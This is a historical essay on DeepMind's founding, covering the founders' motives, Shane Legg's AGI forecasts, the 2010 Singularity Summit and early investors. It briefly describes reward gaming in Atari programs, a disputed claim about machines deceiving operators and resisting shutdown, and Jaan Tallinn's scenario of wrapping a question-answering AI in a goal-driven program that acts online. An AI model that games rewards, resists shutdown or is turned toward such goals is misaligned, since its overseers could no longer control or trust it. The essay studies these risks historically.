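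Suleyman's search led him to Hassabis, whom he had known for years, and Hassabis introduced him to Legg. They invited him to lunchtime seminars at the Gatsby Unit, where he spent time with machine-learning researchers. Suleyman and Hoffman date this to the summer of 2010. In the tianpan.co summary, Hassabis pitches the idea to Suleyman over a game of poker, which would mean that Hassabis recruited Suleyman rather than Suleyman seeking him out. Both accounts could be true if the two friends talked about it more than once. But the poker story needs a better source, because the same summary attributes arguments to Legg's thesis, about machines deceiving their operators and resisting being switched off, that don't appear in its closing chapter.

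In both versions, Suleyman came last, after the Copenhagen talks of December 2009, when Hassabis and Legg had already met. He remembers being won over by Legg's definition of intelligence, which is distinct from the warning at the end of Legg's thesis. Engineers could use the definition to measure progress, and this first gave Suleyman hope that the problem might be tractable.

Suleyman described his motive again in *Mustafa Suleyman Interview Defining AI Intelligence*, recorded after he joined Microsoft. He said that it is very hard to intervene in an economy or a food system and be confident of the result, and that people need AI that can make good predictions about such complicated things. He also said the founders were committed to AGI from the start, and chose a company because no university or government project would pay for work on that scale. The motive fits his work before 2010,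 which was mostly trying to get complicated groups of people to solve social problems. Some of the detail clearly comes from a later period. For instance, he told Hoffman that he had been a committed "effective altruist" as a student, but the movement adopted that name only in 2011.

His attitude to AGI risk is harder to pin down. In 2023 he discussed *The Coming Wave*, his book with Michael Bhaskar, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that treats AI risk as a priority. He spoke of "we in the AGI safety community" and recalled going to a conference in Oxford in 2011 where people passed round a sheet of paper and wrote down when they expected AGI. He said he had always felt like "the weirdo in the corner" urging caution. But he also said he was not in the "intelligence explosion camp", and that the obsession with superintelligence had been a distraction that put policymakers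 off. He worried most about people misusing AI and power spreading to too many hands. If he felt the same way in 2010, he and Legg were both concerned about the consequences of AGI, but mostly about different ones.

### The mission statement and the business plan

DeepMind's best-known description of its purpose is to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that this two-step plan was literally the business plan he took to British venture capitalists in 2010. Britain had few of them to approach, and those he met were "quite confused".

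The wording may well go back to 2010, but the evidence for that is later. Hodson wrote in 2019 that the mission statement had been the same in November 2010, without saying how he knew. UCL ELLIS's *General Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a notice for a talk Hassabis gave at UCL that May, is closer to the time and does not use the slogan. A seminar notice didn't need one, though, so its absence doesn't show that Hassabis hadn't thought of it. The notice describes DeepMind as a place for "long-term ambitious research" that combines deep learning, reinforcement learning and neuroscience to build general-purpose learning algorithms. It also wrongly dates the company's founding to 2011.

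Later versions of the mission statement keep the first half and change the second. TIME says the founders meant to solve intelligence by developing AGI and use it "to solve humanity's problems", which sounds more like Suleyman than Hassabis. An undated company profile in StratML, a collection of organisations' strategic plans, mentions AI research and "its application for positive" ends. Hassabis explained at Stanford that the founders meant building AGI when they said "solve intelligence", and that he specifically meant science and medicine by "everything else".

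None of these versions includes the word "safely", but slogans leave most things out, so this isn't strong evidence about what anyone believed. Step two does make a large assumption, however, which is that people will be able to use AGI as a tool once they have it. The Singularity Institute's central worry was that they wouldn't be able to, and that a machine capable of solving everything else would by then be pursuing its own goals. A founder who shared this worry would have needed to add a step between steps one and two, or to count controlling the machine as part of solving intelligence. Legg's writing suggests that he would have wanted one or the other.

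The business plan might show whether the founders wrote such a step down. In a chapter that UX Magazine reprinted as *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby quotes the plan's criticism of "the mistaken yet highly influential hypotheses… that language is intelligence expressed". He uses the line to explain why Hassabis was slow to see the importance of language models, so the fact that it doesn't mention safety doesn't show whether other pages did. Hodson adds that Hassabis had sketched a way for the company to support itself by designing games and spending the proceeds on research. The parts of the plan that journalists and Hassabis have described are about the goal, the method and the money.

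Hassabis told Fortune (2026) that "we planned for success even back in 2010", although nothing was working at the time. He was talking about basing DeepMind in London, because he thought the people who make AGI shouldn't all come from one small part of the United States. The remark is about who should have a say in AGI, and it doesn't show how worried he was about the risks.

### Brains, rewards and games

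The founders planned to carry out step one by using the brain's general methods as a guide, building programs that learned from reward, and testing them on games.

Legg had explained why the brain was useful to AGI designers in the comments on his December 2009 forecast. Designers face a huge number of possible designs, most of which won't work. The brain is a working design, so each fact about how it operates rules out a great many alternatives and quickly narrows the search. His main example was that the brain appears to use a form of temporal difference learning, a reinforcement learning method that computer scientists already knew. People had often told him that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI, and he thought the brain's apparent use of it was a good hint that they were wrong.

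In temporal difference learning, a program learns from changes in its own expectations and doesn't have to wait for the final result:

1. In each situation, the program estimates how much reward it can expect from there on.
2. It acts, collects any reward, and makes a new estimate from the situation it has reached.
3. If the reward and the new estimate together come to more than the old estimate, the old one was too low, and the program raises it a little. If they come to less, it lowers it.

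Suppose a program playing table tennis estimates that it has a 50% chance of winning the point. It moves its bat, and its estimate rises to 80%. If it corrects each estimate by a tenth of the difference, it raises its estimate for the first position from 50% to 53%. After thousands of rallies the estimates become accurate, and the program can choose moves that lead to positions with a high chance of winning.

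By 2010, researchers had mostly tried reinforcement learning on toy problems, such as finding a way around a small grid of squares. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that it wasn't clear the method would ever work on anything bigger. DeepMind's first serious test was *Pong*, the Atari table tennis game from the 1970s. The program received only the 20,000 or so pixels on the screen, with no information about what a ball was or where to find one. For months it lost every game 21–0, and Hassabis began to think that the company might be ten or twenty years too early. Then the program won a point, and before long it was winning games.

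DeepMind's finished system, DQN, combined a neural network that learned to interpret the pixels with reinforcement learning, which used the result to choose moves. Suleyman told Hoffman about watching it play *Breakout*, in which the player knocks down a wall with a ball. The program learned to dig a tunnel through one side and send the ball behind the wall, where it scored many points with little effort. For Suleyman, who hadn't known the trick himself, this was the "holy grail", a machine making the kind of discovery he hoped could one day help with real problems. The same result could have worried someone who feared AGI, since the program had raised its score in a way its makers did not expect.

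Hassabis chose games for practical reasons. They are self-contained, people have designed them to be challenging, and the score shows exactly how well a program is doing. A program can also play as often as it likes in what he called "a safe scenario", meaning that losing does no harm. The phrase doesn't refer to AGI risk.

Games also suited the scepticism about language in the business plan. Hassabis thought words were only symbols, and that a machine could not understand "weight" or "dog" without some experience of the things themselves. A game gave the machine a small world to act in. He told Mallaby that he had misjudged this, because language contained far more knowledge of the world than he had expected.

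A set of different games is a rough practical version of Legg's measure of intelligence. Each game is an environment and its score is the reward, so the founders could use the scores to see whether they were getting closer to AGI. Like Legg's equation, though, the scores measured only ability, so the company couldn't use them to tell whether its programs were becoming safer.

That need not have troubled a cautious founder in 2010, because a program that was still losing at *Pong* was not dangerous. Even Goertzel had recommended starting with limited systems. Hassabis has said that he saw DeepMind as a twenty-year project, which would put AGI at around 2030, close to Legg's estimate. On that schedule, the founders' programs would be harmless for years. But Legg had also argued that people should start preparing long before AGI looked close, so the long timeline was a reason to start safety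 work early, even if it was also an excuse to delay it.

### One team in seclusion

Mallaby says that Hassabis's idea for making AGI safe was about who would build it. In a passage that *Book review* quotes, he writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd" but shared its assumption that safe AI was most likely to come from a singleton, a single project that controls the most powerful AI and has no rivals. Hassabis imagined bringing elite scientists to a secluded research centre to work only on safe superintelligence. Mallaby compares this to the space station in *Ender's Game* and to the Manhattan Project.

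A singleton could reduce the danger because it could take its time. Suppose a careful team has an AGI that it could switch on now with a 20% chance of catastrophe, or test for another year, which would cut the chance to 5%. With no rivals, it should wait. Now suppose a careless rival is building an AGI with a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the rival has a 25% chance of finishing during that year, waiting carries a total risk of about 14%, so the careful team should still wait. If the rival's chance of finishing is 60%, the risk of waiting rises to 26%, and the careful team makes the world safer by switching on an AGI it knows it hasn't tested properly. These figures are invented, but they illustrate a general problem, which is that competition can make a careful team rush even if its values stay the same.

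The same reasoning gives the careful team a motive to get there first. It can take its extra year only if it is about a year ahead, so it should work as fast as it can until it has that lead. Its rivals may also consider themselves the careful ones and do the same, and each team would then shorten the others' lead. The Manhattan Project is an awkward model because the United States started it largely for fear that Germany would get the bomb first, but continued it after Germany had surrendered.

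Seclusion has other drawbacks. If the only team makes a mistake, there may be nobody outside who knows enough to notice. Seclusion would also leave a small group of people with enormous power.

Legg had already criticised a very similar plan in *Funding safe AGI*, where he preferred to back several teams. If Hassabis already believed in a singleton by 2010, he was closer to the institute on this point than Legg was, though Legg was the one with ties to it. The two could still work together comfortably, since wanting a single project and wanting to influence the leading teams are both reasons to want one's own team to lead.

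Hassabis told Fortune he had known that DeepMind would "have the field to ourselves for about four or five years". He was explaining why he had stayed in London, where American companies were overlooking talented researchers. Any ambitious founder would have welcomed that head start, not only one who needed it to make the company a singleton.

All the evidence that Hassabis held the singleton idea at the founding is retrospective. Mallaby met him regularly over almost three years after the release of ChatGPT, when several companies were already racing to build AGI and a single secluded team was out of the question. According to TBPN Digest, Hassabis told Mallaby that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI and failing as its steward. That feeling would give him some reason to remember an early plan for good stewardship, and to remember it as clearer than it was. Mallaby writes that the idea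 "bubbled up in conversation periodically", which could refer to 2010 or to several years later.

At the start, DeepMind could not have monopolised anything. The founders took no salary, and Hassabis remembers their entire funding as a couple of million dollars, which he joked in 2026 would no longer pay for an intern.

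## The 2010 Singularity Summit and the first investors

Most of that early money came from Peter Thiel, who had become a venture capitalist after PayPal. Hassabis reached him through the Singularity Summit of August 2010, a conference whose organisers thought AGI might kill everyone. Jaan Tallinn, who had made a fortune from Skype and feared the same thing, later bought a small stake, as did Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX. This list of backers is weak evidence of the founders' motives, because the three men wanted different things and hardly anyone else was willing to fund AGI.

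### Who ran the summit, and who paid

The Singularity Institute ran the summit, and Hodson calls Thiel the billionaire who funded it. That is roughly right, although the conference seems to have paid for itself. When Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011, they told him that the summit made a small profit, according to his notes. The institute as a whole had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel, which was between a third and a half of the total.

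The staff also told Karnofsky that their mission was to make sure somebody built a Friendly AI before anyone built an unfriendly one. They were wary of publishing anything useful for building AGI, because doing so could work directly against that mission. They were less cautious about their conference, which included talks on how to build AGI and how to measure it by two people who were about to start an AGI company.

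The programme was not especially gloomy either, so someone could attend for the promise of AGI and pay little attention to the threat. The LessWrong post *some singularity summit 2010 videos now up* lists the first twelve recordings, and none of their titles mentions danger. The futurist Ray Kurzweil spoke on "The Mind and How to Build One", Goertzel on "AI Against Aging" and Yudkowsky himself on "Simplified Humanism and Positive Futurism".

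### What Hassabis and Legg talked about

Hassabis spoke on Saturday 14 August, under the title "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI". Hodson describes a nervous start in which Hassabis told the audience that he would be talking about different approaches to building AGI, but stalled before saying "AGI".

He argued that researchers had so far taken two approaches to AGI, both mistaken. In symbolic AI, people tried to write down all the rules a thinking machine would need, but he believed the mind's structure was too subtle to describe this way. Other researchers were trying to copy the brain's physical wiring in a computer. He compared the size of that task to mapping every star in the universe, and he thought they were working at the wrong level anyway, like someone tearing open a computer and watching its transistors to find out how Microsoft Excel works.

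Hassabis proposed a course between the two. He said AGI designers should find out what methods the brain uses to process information and then write their own programs to do the same job. For example, recent studies suggested that the brain replays the day's experiences during sleep and draws general principles from them, and he thought AI researchers should build systems that did something similar.

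In an interview two days earlier, The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010), he had said that programs were getting better at perception. He praised a visual recognition system from MIT whose design was based on the brain. But he said no good algorithm existed for getting from perception to abstract knowledge, such as what a city is or how heavy something is. He and his colleagues at UCL were using brain imaging and recordings from single cells to find out how the brain does this, and they planned to build what they learned into an AGI. He thought people trying to copy the whole brain were at least 50 years from AGI.

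A blogger who watched the recording that December gave much the same summary in *Singularity Summit speech by Demis Hassabis* (2010). The blogger, who followed a competing brain-inspired method, disagreed with Hassabis on one technical point, suspecting that a program might get abstract knowledge from sensory data alone.

Danger doesn't come up in the interview, the blogger's notes or Hodson's description of the talk. Hodson's omission is the strongest evidence of the three, because his article is about who should control AGI, and a warning from Hassabis in 2010 would have been an obvious thing to include. Hassabis probably didn't give one, or gave it so briefly that nobody thought it worth recording.

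Legg's talk was about measuring intelligence. His equation adds up an agent's rewards over every computable environment, which no computer could finish doing. At the summit he presented a practical substitute, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), which estimates the sum from a sample of environments. A blogger in the audience thought it was the most interesting talk of the conference and described it in *quantifying artificial intelligence* (2010). Legg had tried the test on MC-AIXI, the cut-down version of AIXI, and had done much of the work only the week before. The test could run a program through more than 1,000 environments automatically, which is enough for a useful estimate. If the environments are chosen at random and each gives a reward between 0 and 1, the typical error in the average over 1,000 of them is at most about 0.016.

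The blogger, not Legg, saw a danger in this. Somebody might use the test to breed programs, repeatedly keeping the ones with the highest scores and varying them. The blogger thought computers weren't yet fast enough, but that with enough computing power this would probably produce a superhuman intelligence that was almost certainly unfriendly to people. The worry arises because Legg's equation scores ability regardless of whether the goal is a good one.

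Legg may have discussed the danger elsewhere at the summit, since he also sat on a panel with Yudkowsky and Goertzel about narrow and general intelligence. But his choice of subject for the talk is surprising. Ten months earlier he had ended his Halloween lecture by discussing the missing theory of Friendly AI, yet he talked about test scores at a conference organised by the people trying to produce that theory. Perhaps he felt that this audience needed no persuading, or simply had a new result to show.

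Legg certainly worried about AGI risk in 2010, but he gave no sign of it in his talk. Other speakers at this conference would probably also have given no warning, whether or not they were worried, so we can't infer from the lack of one in Hassabis's talk whether he was.

### How Hassabis reached Thiel

In Hodson's view, the talk was a pretext for Hassabis to get a minute with Thiel. In *Ego, fear and money*, a *New York Times* article based on interviews with more than 80 people, Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) describe Hassabis walking into a cocktail party at Thiel's house in San Francisco and noticing a chessboard. "I was preparing for that meeting for a year," Hassabis told them. He knew that Thiel loved chess and had decided to use that to approach him.

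According to Business Insider, Hassabis opened his conversation with Thiel by saying that the best chess players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, even though the two pieces have the same value. Thiel was impressed enough to meet all three founders the next day.

The quotation gives some support to Hodson's claim that Hassabis had been pursuing Thiel for a year, though Hodson's sources may have heard this from Hassabis himself.

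Accounts differ on who introduced Hassabis to Thiel. Metz and colleagues write that Yudkowsky did, and that all three founders had some connection to him. Legg's connection is well documented, but the other two may have known Yudkowsky only through Legg. Hodson doesn't mention Yudkowsky. According to LittleSis, a website that tracks ties between powerful people, Hassabis met Thiel at the conference itself, which the site describes as Yudkowsky's. These accounts would be consistent if Thiel gave the party for people at the summit and Yudkowsky introduced the two men there. That would also explain why Hassabis was so keen to be invited, but it is a guess.

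Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also gave Yudkowsky some of the credit. On 3 February 2023 he tweeted that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI and, among other things, had "helped deepmind get funded" when hardly anyone took AGI seriously. Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter, read the tweet as a jab at a man who had been accusing Altman and his peers of bringing about human extinction. Altman didn't say how he knew about the funding. He could have meant an introduction at a party, or just that Yudkowsky had spent years getting people like Thiel interested in AGI. The tweet came ten months before the *Times* article, so Altman wasn't repeating the article, but both may come from the same Silicon Valley story.

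If Yudkowsky did make the introduction, nobody has reported why. Given its view of the danger, the institute had reason to worry about a start-up that meant to build AGI without a proof of safety. He may have thought that these founders would be more careful than most. He may equally have thought that they had no chance of succeeding, or he may just have been polite to a speaker at his own conference. Only the first reason would suggest that the founders had a reputation for caution in 2010.

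### The first round

Hodson reports that DeepMind raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel. Metz and colleagues attribute the £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) to Thiel and his venture capital firm together. Business Insider credits Thiel alone and adds that this was one of his first investments outside Silicon Valley. At the same exchange rate, £2 million is about $3.2 million, somewhat more than the couple of million dollars Hassabis remembers as DeepMind's entire funding. He may have been rounding, or thinking of Thiel's share.

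It isn't clear who supplied the other £600,000. It wasn't Tallinn, though people sometimes say it was. In a comment on a post called *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he described the claim as "moderately misleading" because his fund had joined only in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. It is also very unlikely to have been Musk, who first met Hassabis about two years later, according to the *Times*. LittleSis also lists the technology entrepreneur Scott Banister and Horizons Ventures, an investment firm that specialises in science, among DeepMind's owners, but gives no dates.

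Thiel, who provided 70% of the money, is the only investor at the founding whose reasons anyone has reported. Tallinn's and Musk's views can explain only how the company kept going after it was founded.

### Thiel, who feared delay

Thiel had also spoken at the previous year's summit, in 2009. Hodson writes that Thiel's biggest fear for the future, as he described it there, was that the singularity would take too long to come, rather than a robot uprising. He thought the world needed new technology to hold off economic decline. This is good evidence of his attitude, because he said it a year before he had any stake in DeepMind, and he wasn't telling his audience what they wanted to hear, since they included some of the people most worried about a robot uprising.

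Mallaby writes that Thiel was comfortable backing DeepMind in 2010 partly because it was a contrarian bet. By late 2012 Thiel had decided against investing more because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream.

The market for AI researchers was changing fast in 2012, even though most people had never heard of AGI. That autumn Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto published a program that recognised everyday objects with surprising accuracy. They then auctioned their company, and Google won with a bid of $44 million, about fourteen times what DeepMind had raised in its first round. DeepMind also bid but soon dropped out. An investor looking for ideas that nobody else believed in could reasonably have concluded that DeepMind's had become "too mainstream".

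None of these reasons concerns safety. Someone who had invested to keep some influence over a dangerous technology would have had more reason to stay involved in 2012, when the technology was starting to work.

Still, Thiel was also paying for a large part of the Singularity Institute, which wanted nobody to build AGI until it was provably safe, so he probably cared about more than speed. His $250,000 was about a ninth of what DeepMind got, but the two sums aren't quite comparable, because DeepMind's was an investment he could hope to get back. Perhaps he thought the danger was real but less pressing than stagnation. Or perhaps he liked to support unfashionable people who took AGI seriously and didn't much mind which side of the argument they were on. The second possibility would fit the account of DeepMind's origins in which hope and fear of AGI belonged to one movement.

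### Tallinn, who feared disaster

Of the first investors, Tallinn is the one whose concern about AGI risk is easiest to document. He told the online magazine Edge that he started reading Yudkowsky in 2009, while a lawsuit kept him from his work at Skype. Yudkowsky's argument persuaded him that powerful AI would not turn out well by default, and the two men met. The institute's staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn then spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for anyone with a good rebuttal. He didn't find one, and became a donor.

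Karnofsky followed this up with Tallinn directly, in a phone call on 10 May and six weeks of emails, which they published (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). The exchange is a better record of Tallinn's views than a speech to supporters would be, because Karnofsky doubted that the institute's work was useful and pressed him hard. Tallinn put the probability of humanity dying in an AGI disaster in double digits, and he thought there was at least a 10% chance of AGI within two decades. Karnofsky objected that making safety tools so early was like designing Facebook before the internet existed. Tallinn replied by comparing himself to a man with a terminal disease, for whom doing nothing would be much worse.

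They argued longest over whether an AGI could be a mere tool. Karnofsky imagined something like Google Maps, which recommends a route and leaves the driving to a person. In the same way, an AGI could predict what various actions would lead to and report the best one. Tallinn answered that it would be trivial to turn such a tool into something that acts:

1. Somebody has a program that only answers questions about what would happen if people did this or that.
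2. Somebody else writes a short "master" program with a measurable goal. Tallinn's example was to have as little oxygen in the atmosphere as possible.
3. The master program asks the first one which data to send out over the internet to bring this about, sends it, and asks again.

This could end in disaster even if the first program has no desires of its own. Karnofsky replied that people wouldn't connect a tool to the outside world until they were very confident it was safe, and that he was more afraid of somebody using it to seize power. Tallinn suggested that competition would make restraint difficult, because rival groups would be under "enormous strategic pressure" to make their own system the most powerful.

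The dispute is relevant to DeepMind's two-step plan, which treats AGI as a tool, because one of the company's investors thought such a tool would be dangerously easy to turn into something else.

Tallinn didn't mention DeepMind in the exchange with Karnofsky, but he gave some general reasons that would apply to investing in it. He said that the world needed many more research groups that cared about safety, "be they commercial or not", and that he knew of only two to five. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call and suggested that a company like Google or Facebook might make the institute's work irrelevant. Tallinn thought neuroscientists and AGI start-ups were more likely to do that, and DeepMind was an AGI start-up run by a neuroscientist. He didn't name the two to five groups that he thought cared about safety. If DeepMind was one of them, a well-informed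 and worried outsider believed within a year of the founding that its founders took safety seriously, which would be valuable evidence that they did.

The Edge interview contains a second possible reason. Tallinn said that everyone who helps create a new technology, including its funders, is responsible for making sure it does good. He also said that he had become calmer about AI, perhaps because of his long exposure to AI companies, whose people he knew to be well-meaning. A 1% stake gives an investor that sort of exposure, and perhaps a hearing when he is worried, but not control.

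Tallinn himself had identified a problem with this strategy. If rival groups push each other into taking risks, each new careful group is also one more rival. He would have been right to back DeepMind if its founders were much more careful than whoever would otherwise have been in the lead, and if their success didn't draw many others into the race. In 2011 he had some basis for judging the first condition but almost none for judging the second.

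### Musk and the lunch at SpaceX

According to Metz and colleagues, Musk first met Hassabis about two years after Thiel's investment, so in roughly 2012. They met at a conference organised by Thiel's investment fund, which had also invested in SpaceX. Hassabis then arranged a tour of SpaceX's headquarters, where he and Musk had lunch. Musk said he planned to colonise Mars so that people could escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work, provided that superintelligent machines didn't follow people to Mars and destroy humanity there too.

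Musk had not thought of that, and the remark left him speechless. He soon invested in DeepMind, according to Metz and colleagues, to be closer to the technology's creation. The investment broke his informal rule against putting money into companies he didn't run. Musk later gave a similar reason, saying he had wanted to keep watch on the field.

The journalists don't say who told them about the lunch. The story makes Hassabis look quick-witted and Musk far-sighted, so either could have embellished it over the years. Musk had a further reason to do so, because he tried to buy DeepMind in 2014, failed, and then helped to found OpenAI as a rival. Both moves look better if he had been trying to guard against the dangers of AI from the start. But the broken rule suggests that he saw DeepMind as more than an ordinary investment.

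If the story is accurate, by about 2012 Hassabis was talking about machines wiping out humanity, before Google bought DeepMind and before such talk became common among people who ran AI laboratories. By this account Musk had never considered the danger, so Hassabis wasn't appealing to an existing fear of AI. But Musk plainly worried about how humanity might end, and Hassabis, who had spent a year finding out that Thiel liked chess, might well have noticed what Musk liked to talk about. He could have believed what he said and also known it would appeal to Musk.

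### What the backers can tell us about the founders

DeepMind's early money came from people close to the Singularity Institute, but that does not show that safety was the company's aim. The most important investor in 2010 was close to the institute but wanted AGI sooner. Tallinn, who was both close to the institute and concerned about safety, invested later and took a small stake. Musk got his fear of superintelligence from Hassabis, not from the institute.

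It also has a more general weakness, which is that a company's backers are weaker evidence of its founder's motives when few others would have funded it. Suppose that, before we know where the money came from, a founder's main motive is equally likely to have been safety or science, and that 90% of safety-minded founders would end up with money from the institute's circle. If scientific founders could raise money almost anywhere, perhaps only 20% of them would end up with money from that circle, and learning that a founder had done so would raise the probability of a safety motive from 50% to 82%. But if almost nobody else would fund AGI, perhaps 70% of scientific founders would end up there too, and the probability would rise only to 56%.

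Tremendous' *why almost every investor passed on deepmind* (2026), a post on an angel investor's blog, quotes Hassabis's recollection that "finding initial funding for this was very hard". The blogger thinks that most investors had sensible reasons to refuse, since DeepMind had no product and no revenue. Hassabis said that British venture capitalists hadn't understood the plan. In 2010 the founders needed somebody rich who already believed in AGI. There were very few such people, and the Singularity Summit was the natural place to find them.

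The founders did have some choice, however. Hassabis spent a year pursuing Thiel, and Hodson notes that he has never explained why he wanted Thiel in particular. Passing over easier money for a backer who understood the danger would be real evidence of a safety motive, but nobody has reported that easier money was available. Thiel's main fear was delay, which would have made him a strange choice for a founder seeking a backer concerned about safety.

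Metz and colleagues claim more than the funding evidence supports. They write that the founders "wholeheartedly believed" in 2010 that understanding the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world. They name no source for this, and the only founder they quote on it is Suleyman, who defends the general idea of developing AI while reducing its downsides. Legg's early writing makes the claim believable for him, but for Hassabis and Suleyman it rests on what people told reporters in 2023.

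Even if Thiel's reasons for investing had nothing to do with safety, safety could still have been the point of the company, because investors and founders often want different things. A founder who was terrified of AGI, and convinced that someone careful had to build it first, would have needed Thiel's money just as badly as one who was merely curious. He would also have had good reason to keep his fears out of the pitch, given what Thiel had told the summit the year before. The talk about bishops and knights shows what Hassabis thought would interest Thiel, much as the remark about Mars shows what he thought would interest Musk.

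Thiel's reasons for investing matter more to the question of who controlled DeepMind. Hodson puts the price of the sale to Google at $600 million and the early investors' return at 5,000%. If that return applies to Thiel's whole £1.4 million, his share was worth around $115 million, or nearly a fifth of the company, and it would have been larger before later investors diluted it. The founders had therefore given a large stake in an AGI company to someone who wanted AGI to come faster. People who thought the danger overwhelming might have asked for conditions in return, such as giving outsiders a say in how the company used its technology. Hodson and the *Times* reporters both describe conditions of that kind in the sale to Google, when two large companies wanted to buy DeepMind, but neither mentions any in the first round. In 2010 the founders had one major backer and no product, and they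 might have raised no money if they had asked Thiel for such terms.

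## What DeepMind said and did about safety in its first years

In 2011, within about a year of founding DeepMind, Legg answered written questions about the dangers of AI for the forum LessWrong. No other founder seems to have said anything so direct in public during the company's first years. Alexander Kruel sent the questions to find out how seriously researchers took AI risk. He continued the interviews until 2013, according to *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*. *Interview series on risks from AI* also lists Laurent Orseau as an interviewee, who later co-wrote an early DeepMind paper on safety.

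Kruel introduced Legg as a computer scientist who had worked with Hutter on theoretical models of superintelligent machines, and mentioned the thesis and the prize. Neither man mentioned DeepMind, so readers could not tell from the interview that Legg was trying to build the kind of machine he was describing. Legg's answers are better evidence because he was not promoting a company or reassuring anyone about it. He had some reason to stress the danger on LessWrong, which Yudkowsky had founded, but he disagreed with Yudkowsky's institute on the question it cared about most.

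### What Legg said in 2011

Legg gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no war or other disaster. His forecast had probably not changed since December 2009, although he was then 90% confident of a date between 2018 and 2036. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that he was leaving his forecast unchanged. He added that he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, which would have learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple new problems.

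Kruel also asked how likely "badly done AI" was to cause human extinction. Legg put the chance of extinction within a year of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He thought humans would probably die out eventually and that technology would probably play a part, but he saw a big difference between this happening within a year of human-level AI and within a million years.

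That range is Legg's answer to Kruel's question about AI that somebody had built badly, not his overall estimate of the chance that AI would kill everyone. If there were an even chance of somebody building AI badly, the overall risk from it would be between 2.5% and 25%. Even 2.5% is very high for something a person is trying to build. Legg also called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease a close second, though he said he knew little about diseases.

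He was less certain than the institute about what would follow human-level AGI. He expected the people who understood the first such system to scale it up well beyond human ability before it started improving itself. He thought its progress could then be very fast, or could stall as extra computing power brought smaller gains. If people did the first round of scaling, they would have a chance to stop and work on safety before going further. His 2009 proposal in *Funding safe AGI* had depended on such a chance.

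Legg thought the world should spend much more on reducing the risk, but he saw the main obstacle as cultural. Until more people believed they might live to see human-level AGI, he said, serious study of its dangers would "remain fringe". He also saw a problem with more attention, because by the time mainstream researchers were worried, large companies and governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race.

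A founder who believed this had a reason to say little about AGI, since publicity could help start the race. The belief was also convenient for the founder of a small, secretive company with few competitors. But secrecy has risks too, because a government that discovers a hidden AGI project may panic more than one that has known about it all along.

### The chicken and the egg

Kruel asked whether it was important to make AI provably friendly before attempting to solve AGI. The institute thought so. Legg answered that there was "a bit of a chicken and egg issue", and argued as follows:

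- Researchers don't agree on what intelligence is or how to measure it, and they certainly don't agree on how a human-level AI will work.
- They can't easily make something safe if they don't properly understand what it is or how it works.
- They can usefully study some theoretical questions in advance, but until they have "a concrete and grounded understanding of AGI", abstract analysis will be very shaky.

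Karnofsky pressed a similar objection with Tallinn that year. He was sceptical of the institute's work, whereas Legg thought AGI was the biggest danger of the century.

If Legg was right, a person who feared AGI had a good reason to help build it, because that was the way to learn enough to make it safe. That person also had a reason to do little safety work at first, though not to do none, since Legg accepted that some theory was useful early on. But Legg didn't say how much understanding would be enough to start safety work in earnest, so a company could put it off year after year on the grounds that its latest system was still not much like AGI.

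One LessWrong commenter replied that trying to understand AGI is different from trying to build one, and that researchers could study a range of possible designs, verify that the range was safe, and only then explore within it. Legg's own career partly supports this objection, because he had learned a good deal about intelligence from AIXI, which nobody can build. But AIXI also illustrates Legg's point. Any program that runs on a real computer has to take shortcuts, so a proof about the ideal version may not hold for it. Someone choosing in 2011 which range of designs to verify would also have had to guess which kind would succeed.

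The argument is also weak because the knowledge needed to make AGI safe may be much the same as the knowledge needed to build it. If so, safety researchers would have only the time between understanding AGI and switching it on to work, and several teams might reach that stage at the same time. Legg would probably have replied that early systems, too weak to do harm, could show researchers what to worry about. That is a reasonable answer, but it means that safety work should start once such systems exist, and DeepMind had one by 2013.

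### The Atari paper

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, December 2013) introduced DQN, the game-playing program that had impressed Suleyman. DQN learned seven Atari games from screen images and scores, using the same network design and settings for each. It beat all earlier programs on six of the games and an expert human player on three. It was still far worse than the human at games that require long-term strategy, such as *Space Invaders*.

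Kruel had asked Legg what milestone would make him expect human-level AI within five years. Legg said we would be getting close when a machine could learn "a really wide range of games" from raw perception and transfer what it understood from one game to another. DQN met only part of this description, because seven Atari games are not a very wide range and Mnih and colleagues didn't show that learning one game helped with the next. But DeepMind was clearly making progress towards a milestone that Legg, one of its founders, regarded as a warning sign.

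"Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning" does not discuss safety, AGI or its risks. This is little evidence of what the founders thought, because none of them was among the paper's seven authors and machine-learning papers of the time rarely discussed these topics.

In the paper, Mnih and colleagues noted that a rival method had learned to exploit design flaws in several Atari games, and complained that such tricks probably wouldn't work if the game varied slightly. They were concerned with making a fair comparison. Four years later, DeepMind's safety researchers called such behaviour "reward gaming" and treated it as a safety problem. Legg was therefore right that working systems would give safety researchers something concrete to study, but the company took years to publish anything on the subject after the evidence had appeared in its best-known paper.

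### The website and the job notices

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the company had a one-page website. A copy of the page from that October gives the company's mission as "Solve Intelligence", the first half of its famous slogan, and describes combining machine learning and neuroscience to build "powerful general-purpose learning algorithms". The page also invited machine-learning researchers and software engineers to get in touch, but it did not mention safety.

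The website page is a poor guide to what the founders cared about, because they also left out the ethics board they had recently negotiated with Google. An undated job notice, DeepMind's *Research Engineer*, describes the company's goal in almost the same words and is equally uninformative.

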